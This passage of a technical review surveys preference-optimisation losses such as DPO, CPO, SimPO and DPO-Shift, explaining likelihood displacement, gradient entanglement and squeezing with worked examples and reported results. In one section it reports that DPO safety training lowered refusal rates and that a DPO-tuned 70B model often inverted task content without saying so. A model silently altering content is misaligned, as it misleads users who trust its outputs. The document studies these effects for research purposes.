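Li and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift in the model's final hidden states (the vectors from which it computes the next token's probabilities) that was nearly the same for winners and losers. They added the shift from four collapsed runs to the corresponding untrained models. This lowered the scores of winner and loser by 15 to 65 nats per token, where a fall of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7, but changed the gap between the two scores by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats on average. The result is an example, in real models, of the joint fall that the loss permits, since a large drop shared by both scores barely changes the loss.

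The results also show that we can predict little from what a loss permits. Across nine of the base models trained with the same loss, the change in the winner's score ranged from a fall of 21.7 nats to a rise of 1.2. Only the model and the length of training differed.

*ECHO* also directly tests a changed formula. Li and colleagues turned CPO's formula into DPO's by subtracting a reference model's log ratio, keeping length normalisation and β fixed, and ran it on UltraFeedback pairs. They compared the result with ordinary DPO, which has the same formula but uses β = 0.1 and sums log probabilities over the answer instead of averaging them. The win rates are against the untuned base model, with another reward model as judge.

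| Loss, on Llama 2 7B | Formula | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length-normalised, no reference model | CPO | 99% | 25% |
| Length-normalised, with reference model | DPO | 99% | 26% |
| Ordinary DPO | DPO | 3% | 68% |

Changing the scale of the loss had a very large effect here, while changing its formula made almost no difference. Li and colleagues attribute this to how wide the score gap must be before each loss's gradient nearly vanishes. They put that gap at 5/β for length-normalised scores, or about 42 nats per token for their main loss. For ordinary DPO it is only about 0.3 nats per token, because DPO sums scores over tokens, which spreads the required gap across the whole answer.

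By the same measure, the Qwen runs with β = 1 required 5 nats per token. They also started from an instruction-tuned model and included a cross-entropy term. These choices may explain why CPO looked moderate in those runs, so that result can't be attributed to CPO's formula.

### The different-semantics conjecture

Richardson and colleagues noticed that the win rates vary a good deal between subsets. For example, qfUNL's win rate is 57.9% on FLAN and 34.7% on FalseQA. They conjecture that different kinds of preference data rely on different semantics of preference and so need different losses, and they expect this to be widespread.

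The idea is plausible. When a question has one correct answer, accepting the winner should mean rejecting the loser, which is close to "the winner is valid and the loser is not". For two decent poems, "both valid" is a good outcome, so a loss like cCPO that rewards it seems more suitable.

But the table is weak evidence for it. FLAN contains many tasks with very short answers, and Richardson and colleagues counted ties as wins because some tasks call for a single token, such as "yes" or the letter of a multiple-choice option. When both models give the same letter, the tie counts as a win for the new loss. The high FLAN scores of cCPO and qfUNL may therefore partly measure how often they agree with CPO. Outside FLAN, qfUNL scores below 50% on every subset. Its very low FalseQA score has a spread of 6.3 points over three seeds.

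A more basic limitation of the design is that every model trained on the full mixture, and only the test prompts were divided by subset. The results show that the models do better on some prompts than on others, but the conjecture is about which loss to use for which training data. Testing it would require training on each subset separately with several losses and checking whether the best loss changes more between subsets than between training seeds.

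In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) provide better support for matching the loss to the data. They worked mainly with simulated robots, where the true reward is known, so they could control the quality of the preference data. They flipped some of the labels in one setting and mixed behaviour of different quality in another. They then used an evolutionary search to look for the best loss in a family that includes DPO and ORPO, training 256 agents with slightly different losses at each step. The search produced a different loss for each setting, and each beat all the existing losses they tried there.

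The discovered losses differed from existing ones mainly by continuing to optimise long after the winner had become more probable than the loser. Alfano and colleagues used this observation to design a new loss, which they report also did significantly better than existing ones on a language-model task.

The search mostly varied the shape of the penalty and the way probabilities become scores. Moving from log probabilities to log odds corresponds to moving from CPO's truth table to ORPO's, but most functions in the family correspond to no formula. Other automated searches also vary something other than the truth table. Lu, Chan and Holt (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had a language model propose new losses and revise them based on their scores, and the best one blends a logistic with an exponential penalty. *AutoPref* (2026)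 describes a similar search for combinatorial optimisation problems, in which each candidate combines a loss for a single comparison with a rule for weighting the comparisons. These searches make it more credible that the best loss depends on the task, but whether the best truth table also depends on the task is still an open question.

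## Failures observed in preference-tuned language models

DPO's loss stays the same when the winner's and the loser's probabilities fall by the same factor, so its formula allows likelihood displacement but gives no reason to expect it. Only experiments can show whether displacement happens with standard losses, on which pairs, and which answers gain the lost probability. Displacement does happen often. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven earlier reports of DPO lowering both probabilities, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still described displacement as a critical issue for such losses.

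### One prompt and one token

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) ran the smallest experiment, and its result is the hardest to explain away. They used Persona, a dataset in which each prompt contains a statement and the model answers in one token whether it agrees. They fine-tuned each model to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single random prompt with one winner and one loser. The table gives the largest fall in the winner's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and notable tokens whose probability rose.

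| Model | Winner over loser | Winner's probability | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" | – |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "no" | "yes" and variants |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" | – |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no" | "yes", "yeah" |
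| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" | – |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure" | "maybe", "no", "never" |

The largest drop is fairly harmless. Training Llama to prefer "Yes" over "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" to 0.03, but the notable gains went to the lowercase word and versions with a leading space. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred answer, and catastrophic when they are much worse. The catastrophic cases in the table are those where the preferred and rejected answers mean nearly the same thing, as when training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made it say "Yes".

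Displacement does not require limited model capacity, interference between many pairs or tokens, or prior supervised fine-tuning, the causes earlier researchers had proposed. The runs had one pair with one token per answer, and Razin and colleagues found similar results without the fine-tuning stage. They also saw displacement with IPO, as one would expect from two losses that share a formula.

Suppose each answer is one token and the preferred answer, "Yes", starts at a probability of 0.99. The rejected answer, "No", then starts at 0.01 or less. If "Yes" falls to 0.03, the DPO loss improves only if "No" falls by a larger factor, to below about 0.0003. Nearly 97% of the probability is then on other tokens, and the loss is the same whether those tokens mean "yes" or "never".

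### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make fairly safe models safer, as a developer might want to do, using the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. For each unsafe request in SORRY-Bench, each model wrote two answers, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal always beat a non-refusal, and a separate reward model broke ties. They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

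After training, Gemma refused 54.8% of the unsafe training prompts, down from 80.5%, and Llama refused 33.4%, down from 74.4%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Such a pair, like "No" over "Never", ranks one refusal above another. The loss doesn't penalise the compliant answer because it isn't in the pair. Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals, and displacement occurred and refusal rates dropped both times.

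This matters for safety training because the set-up has no obvious mistake. Refusing was the only goal, so a trade-off with helpfulness doesn't explain the drop. The loss fell as it should, so a developer who watched only the loss would have had no warning. Sampling pairs from the model being trained is also standard practice, and a safer model produces more pairs in which both responses are refusals. Repeated rounds of sampling and training could therefore become riskier as the model improves, although Razin and colleagues ran only one round.

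They don't claim that the result is universal, and later work found exceptions. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used DPO on 4,410 pairs to teach models to refuse harmful requests disguised as harmless uses of software tools. Refusal improved for most models, though it stayed poor on the strictest measure. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge, found that OLMo 32B refused more often after each training stage, including DPO.

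*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gives less reassuring evidence from a larger model. It compares Tulu 3 70B before and after its DPO stage, testing whether the model carries out a task faithfully or lets its own beliefs override it. On safety-related items, faithful outputs fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, while outputs that inverted the content without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. The 8B version behaved the same way. These figures show that a DPO stage can change behaviour drastically at 70 billion parameters, but they don't include the winners' probabilities, so the cause may not be displacement. The controlled displacement experiments described here only cover models up to 8 billion parameters.

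### How one gradient step can lower both answers

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log w and log l with respect to the model's parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what one small DPO step on a pair does:

change in log w ≈ C (‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)

change in log l ≈ C (g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

C is a positive number that combines the step size, β and DPO's weight on the pair. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the winner's lead grows whether the two probabilities rise or fall. Yuan and colleagues use the term "gradient entanglement" for the dependence of each probability on the other's gradient.

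Suppose ‖g_w‖² = 1, ‖g_l‖² = 4 and g_w · g_l = 1.5. The winner's log probability then changes by −0.5C and the loser's by −2.5C, so both fall. If we swap the two gradients' lengths, both rise, by 2.5C and 0.5C. A joint rise is also a problem when the loser is a harmful answer that training was meant to suppress. The earlier calculation with a single overlap c could not produce either outcome for CPO because it assumed gradients of equal length. Yuan and colleagues report that the loser's gradient is often larger in practice.

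In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured these quantities for Llama 3 8B on test pairs from UltraFeedback. The product g_w · g_l was positive for 71.4% of pairs, which means that the part of the update that lowers the loser's log probability also lowers the winner's. For 81.7% of pairs, g_w · g_l was smaller than ‖g_l‖², which is the condition for the loser's log probability to fall. After DPO training, the average log probability of both winners and losers had fallen, including on held-out pairs.

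The inner product of the winner's and loser's gradients is large mainly because the two answers share words. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages, using four styles of answer. The winner's probability rose when the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". It fell when they were "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", and fell further when both continued with "based on my judgement". The gradients opposed each other at the word that differed and were nearly parallel at some of the shared words. The model therefore learned the right label but became less likely to write the rest of the sentence.

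Yuan and colleagues also prove that the winner's probability always rises when the answers are single tokens, yet it fell in every Persona run. Their proof assumes that training changes only the model's last layer and that the model initially spreads its probability evenly over some set of tokens. The second assumption is unnecessary, because when only the last layer changes, the step in log w is proportional to 1 − w + l, which is positive for any starting probabilities. Real training also changes the earlier layers, so the proof does not rule out the drop in the Persona runs.

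### The embedding account and the CHES score

A language model turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding, and stores an unembedding vector W_z for every token z. The product h · W_z is the token's logit, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. For a one-token winner and loser with probabilities w and l, log w − log l = h · (W_w − W_l), because the softmax's normalising constant cancels. Increasing the winner's lead therefore moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, and every other token's logit changes in proportion to W_z · (W_w − W_l). The logits that rise most belong to tokens whose unembeddings point along W_w − W_l, and these tokens need not resemble the winner.

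A one-dimensional example shows how training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Suppose each token's unembedding is a single number for how negative the token is, with "No" at 1, "Never" at 2 and "Yes" at −1. The winner minus the loser is 1 − 2 = −1, so training lowers the hidden state h. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Never" and 0.05 for "Yes", and training lowers h by 2 while the unembeddings stay fixed, the logits change by −2, −4 and +2. The probabilities become 0.24, 0.004 and 0.76, which makes "Yes" the most likely answer, even though the DPO loss with β = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.13.

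Razin and colleagues prove a general version in which the unembeddings also change. At any moment in training on a single one-token pair, log w falls faster (or rises more slowly) the larger this quantity is:

W_w · W_l + Σ P(z) W_z · (W_w − W_l),

where the sum runs over all tokens z other than the winner and the loser, and P(z) is the model's probability for z. The first term is large when the winner and loser have similar unembeddings. The second is large when tokens that are already probable point along the difference. They also find that much of W_w − W_l is often at right angles to W_w. Since unembeddings tend to encode meaning, this would explain why tokens unrelated or opposite to the winner can gain.

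Longer answers have a hidden embedding at every position. Let S_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the winner's tokens, one for each token, and let S_l be the same sum for the loser. In symbols,

S_w = Σₖ h(prompt, first k − 1 tokens of the winner), for k from 1 to the winner's length.

The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score is then

CHES = S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖².

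The exact theorem multiplies each product of two hidden embeddings by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's next-token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients are mostly positive in practice and set them all to 1 to get the score. With S_w = (3, 1), the score is 14 − 10 = 4 for S_l = (4, 2) and 0 − 10 = −10 for S_l = (−1, 3), so it predicts more displacement in the first case.

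The score has the same form as the condition for entanglement. It is positive when S_w · S_l exceeds ‖S_w‖², just as the winner's probability falls when g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². It uses sums computed in one pass through the data instead of gradients over billions of parameters. For one-token answers, both sums equal the same vector h and the score is always 0, so the Persona results must come from the unembeddings alone. Displacement needs answers that are similar but not identical, because identical answers score 0 and give DPO no gradient. Yang and colleagues quote such a pair from UltraFeedback, in which the winner and loser are both "Female."

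To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it and took five subsets of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained OLMo 1B, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B on each subset separately. In every model, subsets with higher scores made the winners' log probabilities fall more, while the lowest-scoring subsets made them rise. Ranking the pairs by the number of edits between the answers, or by the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement. Razin and colleagues report similar results on the AlpacaFarm dataset and with the IPO loss.

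The score partly measures length. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a longer loser adds more positive terms to S_w · S_l. The loser was often longer than the winner in high-scoring pairs and shorter in low-scoring ones. The five subsets therefore don't separate the effect of similar content from that of different lengths. In the refusal data, a version of the score that divides by length still ranked pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals above mixed pairs, so length can't be the whole explanation.

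Razin and colleagues also extend the theory to several pairs and show that other pairs can make a winner's probability fall further. This happens when the winner for one prompt is the loser for another, but it can also happen when the preferences are distinct. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a DPO update also raises the probability of answers similar in meaning to the winner. With many pairs, updates on one pair interfere with related answers in others, and the paper suggests this may also cause displacement.

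### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) starts from the part of the loss that lowers the probability of the rejected response. Lowering a token's log probability by gradient descent also raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability. The next table shows one such step, of size 1, on the logits of four tokens. In the middle column the step lowers the log probability of D, which was already unlikely, and in the last column it lowers that of A, the most likely token.

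| Token | Before | After a push against D | After a push against A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

D could lose only one percentage point, but B lost more than six and A gained nine. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, because nearly all the other tokens lose probability to the most likely one. If B is a word in the winner, the winner becomes less likely even though the step targeted only D. Pushing down a likely token doesn't have this effect, and in this example it raises the probability of all the others. Ren and Sutherland argue that this is one reason training on answers sampled from the model tends to work better than training on answers from elsewhere, which often have low probability under the model.

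They trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 pairs, and tracked the log probabilities of many kinds of answer during training. Under DPO, winners, losers, paraphrases of both and unrelated sentences all became less likely. They also tracked the sequence formed by taking the model's most likely token at each position, given the winner's preceding words. Its log probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. During supervised fine-tuning, the winner's own log probability had risen less, from −130 to −90. A model that puts this much probability on its top tokens easily starts to repeat itself, so squeezing may also have contributed to the collapse into repetition in the *ECHO* runs.

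Later work has extended the analysis. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes squeezing in models that process images and text, and traces it to "easy negatives", on which the loss is already small but the gradient against the loser stays large and noisy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* finds that errors grow fastest along directions where the loss has high curvature. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same framework to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates new training answers in every iteration, and derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

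### Whether the explanations compete

| Account | When the winner falls | What gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth table of DPO or CPO | permitted for any pair | not specified |
| Gradient entanglement | g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖² | not specified |
| Embeddings | similar unembeddings, or a high CHES score | for single tokens, those aligned with W_w − W_l |
| Squeezing | the loser is already unlikely | the model's most likely tokens |

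Squeezing and the embedding account lead to different predictions for the Persona runs. With a one-token answer, the winner and loser follow the same text. If a step adjusts the logits directly, the side effects of raising the winner and lowering the loser cancel on every other logit, so only those two logits change. Squeezing can begin only after the answers diverge, and a one-token answer has no later tokens. The winner was also the model's most likely token at the start of these runs, so squeezing should have helped it.

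Squeezing also doesn't explain the refusal experiment well. The pairs came from the model itself, which should have kept the effect mild. Llama usually refused, so concentrating probability on its most likely answers should have made refusals more likely. The embedding account fits both experiments better. Squeezing fits long training on other models' answers, where outputs become repetitive.

The embedding account also has limits. It assumes that training can move each hidden embedding freely, and it describes the change at one moment, not where training ends. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that, for answers longer than one token, it is hard to describe in general which answers become more likely. They could call the refusal result catastrophic because a judge model had already sorted answers into refusals and non-refusals, not because the theory had predicted compliance.

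The logical reading doesn't compete with either account, because it supplies a different part of the same calculation. For a general loss, Yuan and colleagues show that

change in log w ≈ η (d_w ‖g_w‖² − d_l g_w · g_l),

where η is the step size and d_w and d_l are the loss's pushes on the two log probabilities. The winner falls when g_w · g_l exceeds (d_w/d_l)‖g_w‖². The formula, together with its semantics, determines d_w/d_l, and the model and the pair determine the gradients. For DPO and the comparative part of CPO, the ratio d_w/d_l is 1. The earlier overlap thresholds for unCPO and cfUNL, about 0.6 and 0.4, were this same ratio for gradients of equal size.

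Yuan and colleagues' results with Mistral 7B on a summarisation dataset are consistent with this. DPO, with or without a length penalty, lowered the log probabilities of both winner and loser. SimPO and IPO lowered the length-normalised versions. CPO, DPOP, RRHF and SLiC raised the winner's log probability. Each of these four losses has an extra term that favours a probable winner, which increases d_w without changing d_l.

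But the formula can't explain why DPO raises the winner's probability on one set of pairs and lowers it on another. The CHES experiment used the same loss for all five subsets, and whether the winner's probability rose or fell depended on the pairs. DPO lowers it as a side effect of suppressing a similar loser, not through the vacuous satisfaction that drives the unconstrained losses of Richardson and colleagues.

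The DPO loss ignores answers outside the pair being compared, as the logical reading correctly predicts, and *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that sampling the pairs from the model doesn't fix this. In its example, people slightly prefer answer A to B and strongly prefer both to C. The starting model produces only A and B, so C never appears in the data. The loss can then fall while the model moves most of its probability to C, even with unlimited data.

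### Rankings that training leaves wrong

When displacement occurs, the winner often still ends up more probable than the loser, but DPO can also fail to put the winner ahead at all. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model gives the winner at least as much probability as the loser, and reports accuracy below 60% for a range of preference-tuned models on common datasets. The table shows results on AlpacaFarm, along with the median ideal accuracy, over a range of β, that perfect training on the true preferences would reach.

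| Model | Length-normalised (%) | Ideal (%) | Raw probabilities (%) | Ideal (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54 | 98 | 42 | 99 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53 | 97 | 42 | 99 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54 | 73 | 40 | 93 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53 | 97 | 40 | 99 |

The raw scores are below chance because the preferred answers are usually longer, and longer answers have lower probabilities. The length-normalised scores are a fairer measure, but they are hardly better than chance. They are also harder to interpret, since nobody knows how to sample text from length-normalised probabilities.

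Chen and colleagues tracked individual preference pairs while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO. When the validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the margin on pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

They also prove that the tuned model ranks a pair correctly only once the pair's DPO loss is at or below −log σ(βc), where c = log(l₀/w₀) measures how strongly the reference model favours the loser. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. With β = 0.1, the loss has to fall to 0.47 if c = 5, 0.13 if c = 20 and 0.007 if c = 50. A gap of 50 isn't extraordinary for long answers, where log probabilities run into the hundreds.

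The formula recovered from DPO suggests the same thing, since it imposes no constraint where the reference model rejects the winner. This is probably the formula's best prediction about standard DPO, but the theorem is more useful because it gives a threshold for every pair without using logic.

DPO puts the most weight on misranked pairs but rarely corrects them, so *FocalPO* (2025) proposes concentrating on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Gopalan and colleagues add that a model can rank answers incorrectly even at the exact minimum of the loss. In their three-answer example, the trained model puts the second-best answer first.

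A model can rank answers correctly without writing good ones, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their Pythia runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. They suspect that widening the gaps between preferred and rejected answers too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. A developer who trained until the rankings were right might therefore end up with a worse model.

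### Length and style cues

Preference pairs also don't determine which features a model learns to associate with winning. Length is an obvious candidate, since winning answers tend to be longer. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed a DPO variant with a length penalty to address a length bias seen in practice. But annotators may prefer longer answers because they contain more, so longer outputs after training don't by themselves prove that a model has learned length instead of quality.

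The evidence on style is more direct. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on one type of answer at a time and measured how the probabilities of other types changed. Training on one type of answer written by ChatGPT strongly raised the probability of other types it had written, even when their meanings were very different. They suggest that the model recognises idioms that ChatGPT often uses. This is a concern for recipes like Olmo 3's, in which a large model wrote every winner and a much smaller one wrote every loser. Any consistent difference between the two models' writing then predicts the winner, whether or not it makes an answer better.

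Researchers can test what DPO has learned by using the tuned model as a judge, scoring each answer by how much its log probability has risen relative to the reference model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found this implicit reward consistently worse than separately trained reward models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that implicit rewards rely more heavily on superficial token-level cues, so they often generalise worse when the wording changes, and sometimes even on familiar data.

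Comparing explicit and implicit reward models also tests how much of a reward model's behavior the loss determines. Both kinds can use the same data, loss and language model. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden embedding with one extra layer, while an implicit one computes it from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. That difference alone changes how much the model relies on wording.

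## Repairs to the loss and to the data

The CPO and DPO losses do not change when the winner's and loser's probabilities fall by the same factor. If this is why winners become less likely, a loss that penalises such a joint fall should keep the winner's probability up, and a loss that rewards it should make winners even less likely. A change to the loss that preserves this property should have little effect. Researchers have tried all three kinds of change, and have also repaired the data without changing the loss.

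A training step lowers the winner's log probability when g_w · g_l exceeds (d_w/d_l)‖g_w‖², the condition derived in the gradient analysis. Here g_w and g_l are the gradients of the winner's and loser's log probabilities, and d_w and d_l measure how strongly the loss pushes the winner's log probability up and the loser's down. For DPO, d_w/d_l is 1. Repairing the loss can raise this ratio, while repairing the data changes the gradients.

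### A margin that leaves the formula alone

SimPO is useful as a control. Its loss is

−log σ( β [ log w − log l − γ ] ),

with length-normalised probabilities and a fixed margin γ. In the translation by Richardson and colleagues, SimPO has the same truth table as DPO. If β = γ = 1, the misordered pair w = 0.3 and l = 0.5 has a loss of 1.71, compared with 0.98 under CPO. If both probabilities shrink a hundredfold, the loss is still 1.71.

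The margin therefore shouldn't stop the probabilities of both answers from falling together, and it may prolong the fall. Once the winner leads by 2 in log probability, CPO's weight on the pair has dropped to 0.12, but SimPO's is still 0.27. If the gradients on that pair are lowering the winner's probability, SimPO keeps lowering it for longer. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' runs on Mistral 7B, where SimPO lowered the length-normalised log probabilities of both answers.

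When the winner is longer than the loser, as it usually is, SimPO's length normalisation makes it slightly easier for the winner's probability to fall than under DPO. SimPO divides each log probability by the answer's length, so the shorter answer gets the larger weight. With a winner of 60 tokens and a loser of 50, d_w/d_l is 50/60 ≈ 0.83 for the raw log probabilities. Razin and colleagues extend their analysis to losses that weight the two log probabilities differently, and show that a larger weight on the winner helps to keep its probability from falling.

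Two other variants add a term inside the σ that doesn't depend on the trained model's probabilities. Amini and colleagues add an offset, and Park and colleagues add a length penalty. Neither term changes how the loss responds when the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses fall together.

### Cross-entropy on the winner

The most common repair adds the ordinary imitation loss:

−log σ(βρ) − λ log w.

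A joint fall now adds λ to the loss for every unit that log w drops. Razin and colleagues prove that the extra term adds λ‖g_w‖², which is never negative, to the rate at which log w changes.

The ratio d_w/d_l depends heavily on λ. At the start of training with β = 0.1, DPO pushes each log probability with a strength of only 0.05. Adding λ = 0.1 raises the ratio from 1 to 3, and λ = 1 raises it to 21. The ratio keeps growing as the margin between winner and loser grows, because DPO's pushes fade and the push from the cross-entropy does not, so late in training the model is mostly imitating winners.

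This also explains why the cross-entropy term didn't fix the unconstrained losses in the Qwen runs. At the settings used in those runs, β = 1 and λ = 0.01, the term raises cfUNL's d_w/d_l on the earlier length-normalised pair only from 0.39 to 0.42.

This repair is hard to express in the logical reading. The loss keeps the preference by adding two separately computed losses, one for "if the loser is valid, so is the winner" and one for "the winner is valid". Joining these statements with "and", which seems the natural way to read the sum, gives a formula logically equivalent to "the winner is valid", so the preference disappears. For unCPO at w = 0.3 and l = 0.5, the sum is 0.43 + 1.20 = 1.63, while the semantic loss of the combined formula is 1.20. Richardson and colleagues' formulas omit the added term, though their training runs worked best with λ around 0.01 to 0.1.

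### DPOP and repeated propositions

DPOP, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises the winner only when it drops below its reference probability:

−log σ( β [ log(w/w₀) − log(l/l₀) − α max(0, log(w₀/w)) ] ).

When the winner's log probability is below its reference value, DPOP weights it by 1 + α and the loser's by 1, so d_w/d_l = 1 + α. Pal and colleagues used values of α from 5 to 500. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, where the winner's log probability falls by 2 and the loser's by 7, DPO's loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474. With α = 5, DPOP's loss rises from 0.693 to 0.974. Displacement can still lower DPOP's loss, but in this example the loser's log probability would have to fall by more than 12.

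To translate DPOP, Richardson and colleagues set α = 1 and drop the maximum, which gives the ratio

(w² × l₀) / (w₀² × l).

Adding a copy of W and a copy of W₀ changes the core formula to "if L, W₀ and the copy of W₀, then W, the copy of W, and L₀". Giving the copies a weight of 1 whenever the winner is above its reference restores the maximum, because the copies are then certain and have no effect.

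If the copies mean the same as the originals, this is DPO's formula, since "W and W" is just W. Logic therefore discards the repetition that the repair depends on entirely. If we instead count the copies as separate propositions, the truth table wrongly suggests that DPOP permits both probabilities to fall together, because, like DPO's table, it leaves out every row in which the tuned model accepts neither answer. A tenfold fall in both probabilities from the reference actually raises DPOP's loss from 0.69 to 2.40 (with α = β = 1).

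In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, DPOP was among the losses that raised the winner's log probability. The equation predicts this increase, but the formula does not.

### Weakening the loser's term

DPO-Shift, by Yang and colleagues, multiplies the loser's part of the DPO loss by a number f, normally between 0 and 1:

−log σ( β log(w/w₀) − f β log(l/l₀) ).

The ratio d_w/d_l is now 1/f. While the winner's probability is below its reference value, DPOP with strength α equals DPO-Shift with f = 1/(1 + α) and a β that is 1 + α times as large. DPOP's α = 5 corresponds to f ≈ 0.17, much lower than the values from 0.5 to 0.99 that Yang and colleagues tested, and they recommend staying close to 1.

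The DPO-Shift paper compares one step of its method, which multiplies the loser's term in the loss by a factor f < 1, with one step of DPO from the same model. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the winner's and loser's log probabilities. To first order, the winner's log probability is higher after the DPO-Shift step than after the DPO step by (1 − f) times a weighted average of g_w · g_l, and its lead over the loser differs by (1 − f) times a weighted average of g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖². In the paper's measurements on Llama 3 8B, the first average was positive and the second negative. Weakening the loser's term therefore keeps the winner's probability higher but slows the growth of its lead, since pushing the loser down was producing much of that lead.

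The training runs show the same trade-off. As f decreased, the winners in the test data became more probable, but the model ranked fewer pairs correctly, as measured by how much each response's log probability had changed from the reference model. At f = 0.99, the winners' log probabilities were visibly higher than under DPO, with almost no loss of ranking accuracy.

The most informative result comes from crossing f = 1. Consider a long answer pair in which both log probabilities fall by 100 from the reference, with β = 0.1:

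| f | Loss after the joint fall (0.693 before) | Joint fall | Result on UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.974 | penalised | perplexity of 4.5 on test winners |
| 1 (DPO) | 0.693 | permitted | perplexity of 19.0 on test winners |
| 1.05 | 0.474 | rewarded | unreadable responses |

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the typical winning token was about four times as probable at f = 0.95 as under DPO. At f = 1.05, Llama 3 8B quickly broke down. Changing one coefficient by 5% in either direction had the effect one would predict from how the loss treats a joint fall. These runs are better evidence than the Qwen runs that this property matters in a standard loss, because they change nothing else about DPO.

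This is weaker evidence for the formula, because a fractional power such as l^0.95 doesn't fit the translation rules. Using 20 copies of W and 19 of L clears the fraction, but if the copies count as one proposition, the formula is the same as DPO's at f = 0.95, 1 and 1.05. The three runs then differ in the weight each proposition gets.

Higher winner probabilities improved quality only modestly. The next table shows scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, judged by GPT-4o.

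| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| f rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

The low scores at f = 0.5 look real. I wouldn't read much into the gains over DPO, because Llama's score drops by 0.29 between f = 0.9 and f = 0.95, which is more than its largest gain. DPO-Shift also beat DPO in direct comparisons when f was near 1, but the judge scored answers by their closeness to a reference answer from the dataset, which favours a method that raises the probability of the dataset's preferred answers. None of these tests measured refusals.

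### Constraining the pair's probability

A more direct repair is to fix how much probability the pair has in total. *C2-DPO* adds a constraint of the form

φ(w) + φ(l) = φ(w₀) + φ(l₀),

where φ is a function chosen by the designer. If φ is increasing, the winner must end above its reference probability and the loser below it. The argument is short. DPO's solution raises the ratio of w to l. If both probabilities fell, the left side would shrink, and if both rose, it would grow, so the only way to raise the ratio is to move them in opposite directions. The guarantee applies to the exact solution, and training may stop short of it.

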